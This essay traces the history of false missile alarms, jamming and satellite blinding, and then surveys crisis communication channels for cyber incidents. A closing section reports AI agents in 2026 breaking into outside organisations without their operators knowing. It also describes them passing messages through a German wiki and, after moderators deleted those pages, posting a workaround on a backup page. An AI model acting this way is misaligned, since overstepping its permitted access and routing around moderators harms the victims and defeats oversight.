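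The simulated attack of November 1979 entered the warning system through its computers. Technicians had been running the simulation as a test on NORAD's main computers, and nobody could later reproduce the path it took to the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After four months, NORAD's commander was still not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one.

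A simulated attack is harder to dismiss than random errors because it is designed to look real, so officers could not rely on spotting an illogical pattern. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that they learned the alarm was false by asking the radar sites, which were detecting no attack. This check worked because the sensors were still independent of one another, although the displays were not.

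The circuit that failed in June 1980 came after the point where NORAD's computers had finished their analysis. Its false digits could look like a real warning because NORAD constantly tested its lines with messages in the same format as real warnings. Borning points out that the system applied none of the standard error checks to these messages. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending out, so their own screens were clear while the Strategic Air Command's showed missile counts that jumped to 200 or 2,000.

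The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, reports that the same component had already caused a six-second false warning on 28 May. After 3 June, engineers installed software to recognise the error if it recurred. The error recurred on 6 June, but the software did not identify it immediately. Officers kept the 6 June incident below the level of a threat assessment conference, although some bomber crews again started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The diagnosis was still not certain. In July the secretary of defense told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

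Most of the repairs made the parts of the system less dependent on one another. NORAD built a separate site for testing software, changed the format of its line checks and added error checking to outgoing messages, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now had in most cases to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater had found "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the June data were wrong, and they still worried that the same officers might not have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

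### What was left to report

Even the few events that went up a level were over quickly. A computer error at the North Dakota radar caused the threat assessment conference of June 1978, which lasted seven minutes. The one in March 1980 lasted five. In both cases, as in November 1979, the Americans had finished their assessment before Moscow could have replied over the hotline.

A reply would rarely have told them much anyway. Public records give the causes of five threat assessment conferences between 1978 and 1980. Faults in American computers or communications equipment caused three, and the spent rocket body caused one. The missiles of March 1980 caused the fifth, and they are the only cause that Moscow could certainly have explained. Advance notice from Moscow would have been more useful than an American question after the launch, but Article 4 probably did not require it, since the missiles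 came down on Soviet territory.

Nearly all unexplained detections thus stopped being a concern before the United States had reason to consider notifying Moscow. That depended on a catalogue, sensor sites whose staff could be reached by telephone, a second kind of sensor, and crews who handled real launches almost every day. Without them, the United States would have had more than 140 possible threats a year and little basis for deciding which to report.

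## Interference: telling jamming from storms and equipment failure

An officer who doubted a radar track could telephone the radar site or look for the same object on a second sensor. Interference, the other trigger in Article 3, can prevent both checks because it affects the lines and sensors they depend on.

### How interference looks to the operators

When a link fails, data stop arriving and the telephone goes dead. A bombed radar, a cut cable and a broken relay all look the same from the far end of the line. A blinded sensor may still be working, but a very bright source hides the weaker signal of a missile. Similarly, noise from any strong transmission on a radar's frequency can hide the faint echoes of real objects or make false ones appear, and using such noise deliberately is called jamming.

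The US Air Force expected its radars to face jamming. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, describes displays in Colorado Springs that showed whether each radar site was working and whether there were signs of jamming. Similar displays in Omaha and the Pentagon received nearly all the same data. After tests in the summer of 1961, the Air Force also gave each site a noise monitor. Such a monitor can detect unwanted signals, but operators would need other evidence to tell whether anyone was sending them, and who.

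Some of the interference came from the site itself. Early on, vehicles passing near the antennas caused false reports, and so did the signal generators technicians used to service the receivers. The Air Force fitted the vehicles with suppressors and confined the generators to screened rooms. Fishing trawlers also cut the undersea cables that carried the radars' data.

### Why silence could look like an attack

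A government planning a surprise attack has reason to disable the other side's warning system first. Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, a list of Cold War alerts, notes that most analysts expected a Soviet first strike to begin with sabotage. On 28 May 1961, radicals calling themselves the American Republican Army dynamited three microwave towers in Idaho and Montana. The explosions interrupted the Strategic Air Command's alert network and briefly raised fears that Soviet saboteurs were preparing for an attack, though the Soviet Union was not involved.

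A dead line is also harder to assess than a false report of missiles. In June 1980, officers had erratic missile counts to question. When a line goes dead, an officer has no such data and must judge by how likely an attack seems and how likely the equipment is to fail by itself.

### The lost radars of November 1961

Officers at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha had to make that judgement on 24 November 1961. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a Washington Star article, made the incident public the following April. According to the article, a signal board showed something wrong with the warning radar stations in Greenland and Alaska at five in the morning. When the officers tried to check with the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, those lines were dead too.

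Either an attack had begun or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but intelligence agencies had no reports of Soviet preparations for a strike. They also believed that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States and ensure its own destruction. Equipment failure seemed unlikely because the lines had so many back-ups that in theory they could not all fail together.

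Without waiting for an explanation, General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway and prepare to take off. The lines came back a little over four minutes after they had failed, and it was soon clear that nobody had attacked the radars or Colorado Springs. The command let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and half of its bomber force was ready to take off 12½ minutes after Power's first order. Preparations that a Soviet observer might have noticed therefore continued well after the fault had cleared.

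The trouble occurred at the one point where all the back-up lines ran together. Ray's history does not mention the incident, but it helps explain why the designers had felt safe. Each radar station had two separate routes to Colorado Springs. One of Greenland's went by undersea cable to Newfoundland and then overland through New York, Georgia and Texas, while the other crossed Baffin Island and Labrador. Alaska's two routes ran through inland Canada and down the Pacific coast. But all four ended in Colorado Springs, which passed the warning data on to Omaha. A single fault near there could therefore make both radars and the headquarters seem to disappear at once.

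Officers who wrongly believe that their lines fail independently will overestimate the chance of an attack when all the lines go down. Suppose that each of four routes is out of service for one hour in every thousand. If the routes fail independently, all four will be out together for about one hour in 114 million years, so an officer who sees it happen has good reason to suspect an enemy. If they all pass through one relay that is out for one hour in 100,000, they will all be out together for about an hour every 11 years. The officers in Omaha knew how many back-up routes they had, but did not know that those routes passed through the same point.

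Accounts differ on what failed at the meeting point. The Pentagon would not tell Fryklund the exact cause. Chiles attributes the failure to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes it to an AT&T switch. Both accounts could be true, since a technician's error might have disabled a switch, and both are consistent with Fryklund's account that one fault cut everything off.

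The accounts also disagree about how the command learned that it was safe. Chiles writes that it used short-wave radio to confirm that there had been no attack, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung says that a bomber reached one of the radar stations directly. Fryklund mentions neither and says only that the lines came back. Fryklund wrote within months of the event and is probably the most reliable source on its outline, though the Pentagon controlled what could be published. The later retellings contain at least one error. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung and the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* both say that the command lost touch with three radar stations, but the third, in England, did not begin operating until September 1963.

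### The solar storm of May 1967

By May 1967 all three stations were working, and on the 23rd strong radio noise degraded their radars. In *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016) reconstructed what happened from scientific records, Air Force histories and the memories of people involved, some of whom co-wrote the paper. They report that the Air Force at first interpreted the noise as jamming. Commanders then regarded full-scale jamming of warning sensors as a potential act of war, and tension was already high over Vietnam and the Middle East, where war broke out two weeks later.

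The noise came from the sun. A large group of sunspots had produced a series of flares that afternoon, along with some of the strongest solar radio bursts ever recorded. Nobody was measuring the sun at 440 megahertz, the frequency the warning radars used, but a Massachusetts observatory recorded an enormous burst at 606 megahertz, and Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that 440 megahertz was affected too. The radars' location increased the interference because they looked out over the Arctic at a low angle, and in late May the sun stays low in the northern sky for most or all of the night. The sun was above the horizon at all three sites, and the Greenland radar was particularly well aligned with it.

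The storm also disrupted radio communication, which affected how people interpreted the radar noise. Knipp told CBS News that there were three bursts. The second degraded the radio links the Strategic Air Command would have used to reach its aircraft, so people were already on edge when the third began to degrade the radars. An enemy preparing to attack might well have tried to disrupt both the radio links and the radars.

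The Air Force had a small group of solar forecasters at NORAD's headquarters, which began in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. Observatories in New Mexico and Massachusetts were watching the sun that day, and the forecasters used their data to persuade senior officers that the sun was the likely cause of the interference. This took about ten minutes, according to National Geographic. The evidence was strong because it did not come from the radars, and a jammer that puts noise into a receiver cannot also produce a visible flare in a telescope in New Mexico.

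Knipp and colleagues say bombers were in position to take off but apparently did not. They argue that a launch would have been hard to reverse, because the storm had disrupted the radio links needed for a recall and crews had orders to complete the mission unless clearly recalled. Fryklund had reported the opposite rule in 1962, that bombers would turn back unless they received a further order to proceed. If that rule still held in 1967, the main danger was that Soviet radars would detect the bombers on their way.

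The evidence for the storm is much better than the evidence for how close it came to causing a war. Observatories measured the bursts as they happened, whereas the account of the bombers relies largely on recollections and on tributes to the forecasters' commander, Colonel Anderson, who died in 2015. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that there are no detailed accounts of what each bomber base did. But an Air Force text from the early 1980s, which Knipp and colleagues quote, calls the episode a "near incident". It adds that the forecasters told NORAD about the storm in real time, though other military agencies did not know about it and made "uninformed decisions" about how to respond.

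Radar operators had already mistaken solar noise for enemy jamming during the Second World War, and scientists had traced it to the sun. After 1967 the Air Force expanded its solar forecasting, and in 1968 it set up an organisation to supply forecasts across the military. During a series of solar radio bursts on 15 July 2002, a NORAD radar again showed incoming objects that did not exist, but this time forecasters had seen the flare and issued a warning.

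Moscow might have been able to help in 1967. Soviet astronomers could observe the sun too, and any Soviet radar facing it on a similar frequency should have picked up some of the same noise. A solar storm is therefore a good subject for an observer's notice, because the recipient can offer evidence that the sender can check. But the American forecasters needed only about ten minutes, which is less time than one question and answer over the hotline would have taken.

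### The bright sources of 1975

Investigators took much longer to explain what happened to American satellites in the autumn of 1975, four years after Article 3 came into force. Arms Control Wonk's *Blinding Satellites* (2004), by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quotes *Aviation Week* reports from the time. On 18 October a source in the western Soviet Union shone on the infrared sensors of a missile warning satellite over the Indian Ocean, at between 10 and 1,000 times the intensity of a missile launch or a natural source such as a forest fire. Five similar incidents followed, at least one lasting more than four hours. On 17 and 18 November two other Air Force satellites had similar trouble with the infrared sensors they used to find the horizon. None of the satellites was known to have permanent damage.

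Many people in the Pentagon first thought that the Soviet Union was experimenting with lasers. A laser that could blind a warning satellite would remove one of the two kinds of sensor that American officers relied on to confirm an attack. But Donald Rumsfeld, the new secretary of defense, played down the suspicion at his first meeting with the press. The Pentagon soon released background material linking the incidents to breaks in Soviet gas pipelines. Escaping gas can burn fiercely for hours, which fits the longest incident.

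Sources differ on how certain it was that fire caused the 1975 incident. The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow*, published in 1984, reports that a large pipeline fire was by then "widely believed" to be the cause. According to The Space Review, the Pentagon concluded only that gas fires were a possible cause, and still modified its warning satellites to protect them against lasers. The satellites had turned out to be easy to blind, so officials had reason to protect them even if they believed the fire explanation.

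Gas fires are the most likely explanation, but the public evidence for them is weaker than for the solar storm. Neither the Monitor nor the passages Lewis quotes name the pipeline that burned. The sensors were built to find missiles, and could measure a bright source more easily than identify it. Decades later, officials still had few ways to find out why a satellite had failed unexpectedly in orbit, according to Laser Focus World's *Pentagon seeks to detect laser attacks on satellites*.

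Asking Moscow would have been more useful in this case than in the other two. Soviet officials presumably knew whether a pipeline had burned on 18 October, and there was time to wait for an answer. A government testing a laser would have had a motive to blame a fire, but if Moscow had named a place and a time, the United States could have used photographic satellites to check for damage there. Neither Lewis nor the Monitor mentions any notice under Article 3.

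People may agree that a laser is the source but dispute its purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues ‘Hosing’ of Soviet Satellites* describes how, at the end of the Cold War, American ground stations in Hawaii bounced lasers off Soviet spy satellites. Some critics called this a deliberate attempt to blind the satellites. Other scientists and officials said that the lasers only measured the satellites' distance and were harmless.

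### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The most developed rule on interference that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed is in an agreement that also covers lasers. Their most senior military officers signed it in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it came into force on 1 January 1990. It applies in peacetime, when the two countries' forces are operating near each other. The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) gives the full text.

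It defines interference with command and control networks as "actions that hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems that carry signals and information for controlling a side's forces. This settles some of what Article 3 leaves open. Interference must be an action, so a solar storm or a worn-out circuit does not count. Limiting a network is enough, even if nothing is destroyed and the network keeps working. The definition does not mention radio, so it could arguably cover some computer intrusions.

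If personnel of one side detect interference that could harm them or damage their equipment, and believe that nearby forces of the other side are causing it, they "may inform" those forces. Commanders contact each other directly on radio frequencies listed in the agreement, such as 156.8 megahertz for ships and 44.0 megahertz for ground units. If they lack a common language, they can use a table of standard signals and phrases. If they cannot make contact, they pass the matter to others in their own forces, who try the other channels.

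Under the agreement's table of signals, the side that receives such a message is to investigate. If it establishes that its own activities are causing the interference, it "shall take expeditious measures to terminate" them. The two militaries also exchange information about incidents through their defence attachés. A Joint Military Commission meets at least once a year and considers whether each side is complying.

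A side that reports interference can learn something about its source even if nobody answers. If the noise stops soon after the message, the other side was probably causing it. If the noise continues, the source could be the sun, a third country or a jammer whose operators have decided to ignore the message. The agreement does not expressly require a side to say so when it finds it is not responsible, although that answer would have been the most useful one in 1967.

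The rules on lasers are stricter. Personnel who intend to use a laser that could harm the other side's forces must try to warn them beforehand. Personnel who believe the other side is using one dangerously must immediately try to make contact, and those who receive the message must investigate if they are using a laser near the reported location. The agreement does not explain why reporting is compulsory for lasers but optional for interference. One likely reason is that commanders are reluctant to admit that an enemy's jamming works, while a crew facing a dangerous laser mainly wants it to stop.

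The 1989 agreement leaves obligations under earlier agreements unchanged, so its use of "may" does not weaken the duty to give notice under Article 3 of the 1971 agreement. The 1971 duty is also wider in one respect, because an officer must suspect the other side before using the 1989 procedure. The 1989 agreement adds a definition of interference and a duty to stop causing it.

None of the three Cold War cases would have come under the later rule. In 1961 the fault was inside the American telephone network, with no Soviet forces nearby. In 1967 the source was the sun, and the radars were far from Soviet troops. The 1975 incidents would have been excluded even if a laser had caused them, because the agreement's definition of military equipment leaves out spacecraft. If Article 3 had been in force, it could have applied to all three, provided they could have created a risk of nuclear war.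 The later rule is clearer partly because it deals with a simpler problem, in which a commander can ask a neighbouring unit to check its transmitters.

Raynova notes that Canada, Greece and the Czech Republic have similar agreements with Moscow. Raynova also describes an explicit duty to reply in the Vienna Document, a set of rules on military openness that covers Europe. A state worried by another's unusual military activity may ask for an explanation, and the other must answer within 48 hours. That would have been fast enough for the satellite incidents of 1975, but too slow in 1961, when Power gave the order to the bombers within four minutes.

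## Notices about unexplained activity in computer networks

An intruder in a command network may spend months copying files and learning how the system works without causing any of the interference that the 1989 agreement covers. The people who discover the intruder must then judge what the access is for, often with less evidence than a radar crew has about an unidentified object.

### Why an intrusion is hard to interpret

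Spies and saboteurs break into networks in much the same way. They get in with a stolen password or through a software flaw, install code that lets them return, gain wider permissions and map the machines they can reach. Their actions differ only after that, when a spy copies data and a saboteur deletes it, alters it or shuts something down. A defender who finds the intruder before this point sees preparations that would suit either purpose. A spy can also become a saboteur later by sending a different program through the same opening.

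Warning crews treated a missile test as harmless once they had calculated that the missile would land in the ocean. Investigators of a network intrusion have no equivalent calculation. They can search the intruder's code for destructive functions, but the intruder may not have added them yet. They can also consider whether a spy would have reason to choose the target. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services, partly because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. China denied involvement.

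That reasoning is much less useful for a missile warning system, because both spies and saboteurs have reason to break into one. A government wants to know how well its rival can detect an attack, and the same knowledge would help it blind the rival before attacking. It may also be unclear who is responsible, because intruders often work through computers they have taken over in other countries. The address that investigators trace may belong to another victim.

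### The cybersecurity dilemma and entanglement

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that even governments with defensive aims have reason to break into each other's networks. Gaining useful access can take months, so a government that might need it in a crisis has to start well before one. It may also want to see what attacks its rival is preparing so that it can block them. A rival that finds the intruder cannot tell that the motive is defensive, and may respond with intrusions of its own. Each side's efforts to protect itself then make the other feel less safe, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma.

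Critics can point out that governments regularly find foreign spies in their networks and have not gone to war over it. This is good evidence about peacetime but weaker evidence about a crisis, when the same discovery would come alongside troop movements and threats. Another objection is that many intrusions are as hostile as they look. In those cases there is no misunderstanding to clear up, and a message can only warn the intruder to stop.

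James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls it entanglement when the same systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. One example in his *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) is American warning satellites, which detect nuclear missiles but also help to defend against conventional ones. An enemy in a conventional war might attack the satellites only to get its conventional missiles through, but Washington might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. In a 2020 article on cyber warfare, Acton adds that a government could mistake spying on its nuclear systems for sabotage. Malware could also spread to those systems by accident from conventional ones, or the government could blame its opponent for a third party's break-in.

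Published nuclear doctrine makes these mistakes more serious. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider a nuclear response to a significant non-nuclear attack on its warning and command systems. Russia's 2020 doctrine reserved a similar option for attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a war game with 580 players in which some teams had weaknesses in their nuclear command networks. Fear of these weaknesses gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, which is the best evidence against the most alarming version of the argument. The greater danger was that teams with a way into the enemy's network became overconfident and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Weaknesses also encouraged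 some teams to delegate or automate launch decisions, which makes an accident more likely.

Players in a game do not face real missiles, but the result fits the Cold War record, in which officers usually doubted an alarm from a single source. An intrusion is unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself. It would be more dangerous if it looked like a second piece of evidence of an attack, as in 1967, when a solar storm disrupted bomber communications shortly before it disrupted the radars. If engineers found foreign code in a warning network on the day a satellite failed, their government would urgently need to know whether the two were connected.

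### The US–Russian links of 2013

The United States and Russia began planning for such questions when their relations were already strained. *U.S., Russia Work to Expand Cooperation in Cyberspace* (The Moscow Times, 2011) reports that in December 2011 a White House spokeswoman described plans for regular exchanges on technical threats and for "no-fail communications mechanisms" to prevent a crisis from escalating. Presidents Obama and Putin announced the results in June 2013. The White House fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three links.

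| Link | Who communicates | Subject of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computer emergency response teams | Technical staff at the US Department of Homeland Security and their Russian counterparts | Malware and other signs of malicious activity that appear to come from the other country |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Staff on duty around the clock at the State Department and the Russian Ministry of Defence | Formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern |
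| Secure voice line | The US Cybersecurity Coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | A crisis arising from a cybersecurity incident |

The link between the Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up for arms control notices, comes closest to Article 3. In their joint statement, the presidents describe it as a way to exchange urgent messages that can reduce "the risk of misperception, escalation and conflict" (White House, 2013). A government can use the link for an incident of "national concern", a phrase the fact sheet does not define, without having to fear nuclear war or know who caused the incident.

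The message is an inquiry, like the standard 1976 hotline texts on unidentified objects and interference. But Article 3 obliges a government to send a notice, while the fact sheet describes an opportunity to ask and mentions no duty to answer. The Centers have an advantage over the leaders' hotline because their staff are used to exchanging notices.

The voice line differs from the first hotline, which was designed to carry only text. This makes some sense, because the callers would be senior officials rather than presidents, and an intrusion may take a lot of explaining. Exchanges on the technical link were meant to be continuous, so that staff would not have to decide each time whether an event was serious enough to mention.

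The two governments also created a working group on these threats, which first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting*. The group belonged to a presidential commission that the United States suspended the following year, after Russia annexed Crimea. The link between the Risk Reduction Centers remained in operation, and the United States used it for a cyber incident in 2016.

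### The message of October 2016

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used a communications link with Moscow to send a message about Russian interference. In its 2020 report on the government's response, the Senate Intelligence Committee calls the link the "cyber hotline" and says neither government had used it before. Some news reports called it the "Red Phone", but it carries emails and attachments, according to NBC Philadelphia. According to VOA, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the Americans used a template designed for crisis communication.

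By then the message was unlikely to surprise anyone. The head of the CIA had raised the interference with the head of Russia's security service on 4 August, and Obama had confronted Putin in person on 5 September. On 7 October the administration publicly blamed Russia for stealing and releasing emails, and Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning for Putin. Russia replied about a week later, and Rice described the reply as "denial and obfuscation", notable only for a reminder that Russia was a nuclear power.

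The first hotline message referred to the public statement of 7 October and to the scanning of state election systems. In another passage, quoted by NBC, the United States said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied to actions in cyberspace and that it would hold Russia to that law. The Americans later sent more technical details. The committee knew of eight messages, four from each side, but only three had any substance. Russia denied any connection with the activity and said that it had also been a victim of some of it.

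American officials gave different reasons for using this link. Rice told the committee that it was not meant to escalate the dispute, but to answer a frequent Russian objection that Washington was not using the standard channels. A senior official told the press that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging", according to Lawfare. The two explanations are compatible, but the official's suggests a risk. If governments use a crisis link to show anger, the recipient may mistake the next honest question on it for a threat.

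The exchange shows that the equipment worked and that Moscow would answer, but not that the answers helped. Rice thought the warnings as a whole had probably had some effect, because the Russians seemed able to do more and chose not to, but admitted that nobody could be completely sure. Even if Rice was right, the hotline message contributed little, since it repeated warnings Putin had already received, and the Americans considered their warning delivered in September.

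A denial is also very weak evidence in a case like this. If Washington had thought Moscow 70% likely to be responsible and expected a denial either way, its estimate should have stayed at 70% after the denial. A government has more reason to lie about an intrusion than about a stray rocket, because admitting to the intrusion would expose a covert operation, while a rocket launch was usually not meant to be secret and the truth about it may prevent a war. Moscow's claim to be a fellow victim could have been more informative than its denial if it had come with records that American investigators could compare with their own.

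The link might have been more useful earlier, while officials still had something to find out. In late summer the Department of Homeland Security was only beginning to understand the threat to state election systems, and officials assumed the worst. One fear was that intruders would alter voter registration records and cause chaos at polling places. The scanning was consistent with such a plan, but also with simple spying. The administration did not send a formal inquiry at that point. It agreed on a public accusation only in October, and then repeated that accusation over the link.

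### The US–China understanding of 2015

Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on cyber activity in September 2015. Its best-known promise was that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its companies. It also said each side should respond in good time to the other's requests for information and assistance concerning malicious cyber activity. The two governments agreed to cooperate, as far as their laws allowed, with requests to investigate cybercrime, collect electronic evidence and reduce malicious activity coming from their territory.

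On paper, this is closer to a duty to answer than anything in the US–Russian measures. Ministers were to meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side had responded. Officials could raise problems with a request over a new hotline, which opened in 2016. Requests went through law enforcement and cybersecurity agencies, and the understanding treated most incidents as crimes to investigate. The procedure had no obvious place for a general who found strange code in a warning network.

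In one early case, American officials suspected the Chinese government of stealing the personnel records of millions of federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management. After the first ministerial meeting in December 2015, China's state news agency reported that an investigation had found the theft to be an ordinary crime. Chinese police had reportedly arrested some hackers. The Americans got an answer, but outsiders have never seen evidence showing whether the police arrested the right people.

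It is hard to tell whether the understanding changed much else. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency had said publicly that China had broken its promise on trade secrets. Little is publicly known about how either side used the hotline, and China has sometimes not answered American calls on military lines.

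### The UN directory of national contacts

The widest arrangement is a list of people to call. Regional organisations already had such lists, which interface's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* counts among their typical measures. In 2022 a working group open to all UN members agreed to create a global one. It opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026), a history written for the UN's disarmament research institute. By July 2026 it had contacts from 125 states, about two-thirds of the UN's members, the Russian delegate said in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a transcript of the body that now oversees the list.

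The United Nations adopted the directory's rules in 2023. A state may name a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. Each contact writes to their counterpart in the other state, and the diplomats can bring an incident to more senior officials. The directory only supplies names, telephone numbers and email addresses. The two states choose their own channel for discussing the incident and sending confidential material.

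Either kind of contact may raise an "urgent or significant" incident without having to identify a culprit. Under the suggested procedure, the sender calls or emails, describes the incident as fully as possible, says how urgent it is and names an agency to handle it. The recipient answers at once if it can, or says it will look into the matter and estimates how long that will take. Every step is voluntary, and each state decides whether and how to respond.

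Two of the rules make awkward messages easier to send and answer. Under the first, acknowledging a message does not mean agreeing with it, so an official can reply before the government has settled its position. Under the second, telling a state that someone is using its territory for a wrongful act does not in itself imply that the state is responsible. Article 3 had no such protection, although the word "unidentified" partly served the same purpose.

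Most of the known messages are tests. The UN's disarmament office is supposed to send one every six months and ask for a reply within 48 hours, though the first, in June 2024, allowed only 24. According to Digital Watch, a UN official reported that the December 2024 test had succeeded. The directory then had 116 states and nearly 300 contacts. Officials also practised with invented incidents over four days in March 2025, according to the final report of the UN working group. These tests can identify email addresses that no longer work, but they can't show whether a government would answer an embarrassing question during a crisis.

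States have not yet agreed on a standard message. The disarmament office circulated an example in March 2025, but Dominioni lists the template among the questions left to the new body. At that body's session in July 2026, Thailand asked for fields showing how urgent and how confidential a message is. Russia considered the example adequate for diplomats but wanted messages between technicians to include precise technical data. Côte d'Ivoire warned against any procedure that would slow down an emergency exchange. The rules already let a sender leave gaps in a message, so a state can send one about an event that nobody has explained yet.

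The same session produced the clearest public evidence that states have used the directory for real requests, and that some went unanswered. Russia's delegate complained that some states, especially those that accused others of cyberattacks, ignored its requests for political reasons. Russia also said that some of the listed contacts were inactive or lacked the authority to help. Russia is not a neutral source, because it proposed the directory and presented it as an alternative to public accusations. But the countries it seemed to have in mind did not want a duty to answer. Australia warned against overwhelming contacts and "creating unreasonable expectations of response". The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) describes the directory as a voluntary tool for states that have no other means of reaching each other.

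One fair argument for this caution is that a state could send dozens of requests to tie up a rival's staff or learn what its defenders had noticed. Small states would suffer most. Vanuatu's delegate said that the same handful of officials must run all of its channels, and that confidence depends on "the certainty of what happens when one is used". The directory does not yet provide that certainty, and there is no publicly known case in which a message sent through it calmed a dispute.

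### When nobody knows the source

These arrangements differ in how much a government must know before it contacts another. The US–Russian exchange between response teams covers activity that appears to come from the other country, and the US–China promise to reduce malicious activity covers activity from the other's territory. Both therefore require at least a suspected location. Naming a location does not amount to accusing that country's government, since criminals or a third state may be using computers there. But neither arrangement covers an intrusion whose route investigators cannot trace. A government can ask about such an intrusion through either the UN directory or the link between the Risk Reduction Centers. The directory is better suited to this because a government can use it to ask many others whether they have seen the same code, and one of them may have found it earlier.

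Asking another government about an intrusion can still alert the intruder. Defenders who find an intruder often watch quietly to learn what the intruder wants. If they ask the government behind the intrusion, they lose that opportunity, because the intruder can remove the evidence and return by another route. Reporting a radar track also reveals information, but the object cannot change its past path in response. The risk of alerting the intruder is probably one reason governments have preferred to write after they have finished investigating, by which time they are making an accusation.

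None of these arrangements requires a government to send an originator's notice when its own code spreads further than intended, though such a notice would sometimes be the most useful kind. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. If they were right, the Russian military was best able to explain the damage and to say that most of it was unintended, but it also had the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

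## What unexplained AI-driven activity looks like from outside

Whoever released NotPetya knew it was theirs, but in 2026 AI agents broke into several outside organisations without the knowledge of the companies running the agents. One of those companies did not yet suspect its own agents and asked the victim whether the attack had also affected the company.

### From radar tracks to network activity

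In an AI version of Article 3, an "unidentified object" would be unclaimed network activity that seems to come from an AI agent. Interference would mean an AI system disturbing sensors, warning systems or communications.

Defenders usually have to infer that an agent is at work. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports interviews with former officials and security experts about American government networks. An agent breaks in much as a human would, but it works faster and on a larger scale, and it keeps going long after a person would have given up. One of the experts also compared it to someone running a script, so speed alone does not prove that AI is involved.

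The comparison with an object in flight has limits. A missile's track leads back to a launch point, which usually shows who launched it, unless it came from a submarine. An agent's trail, like a human intruder's, may end at another victim's computer. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, from a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Many copies of an agent can also run at once, in several countries.

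Identifying the model would not show who was using it. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A model's developer, the person running it and the owner of the computer it runs on may be in three different countries.

An agent can also react when people notice it. In June 2026, moderators of a German programming wiki began deleting pages that OpenAI's agents were using to exchange messages. According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

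A network can keep a detailed log, which gives investigators one advantage over a radar crew. Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of the intruder's steps, whereas a radar track shows little about an object beyond its path and size.

A small example of interference occurred on 4 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service for distributing software and caused an outage. They had been using the service to send each other messages, so they had no apparent reason to shut it down. No AI agent is publicly known to have caused an outage in a missile warning network. The comparison with jamming fails where AI is part of the warning system, because a model can then produce a false reading without outside interference.

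### Five possible causes

A government that finds such activity has at least five explanations to consider.

| Cause | What the observer might notice | Who could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acting beyond its instructions | Fast, persistent activity with no obvious political or financial purpose | The organisation running the agent, once it has found out |
| Criminals using AI | Theft, extortion or stolen data for sale | The criminals, or police who catch them |
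| A state operation | Interest in military, political or industrial secrets | The government responsible, which has reason to deny it |
| An error in a model that interprets sensor data | A detection that other sensors do not support | The observer's own engineers |
| An ordinary fault or script mistaken for AI | Rapid or repetitive activity, or a sudden failure | The observer's own engineers, or the software's owner |

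A message to another government is most likely to help with the first cause, because someone abroad may be able to explain the activity and would rather admit a mistake than be suspected of an attack.

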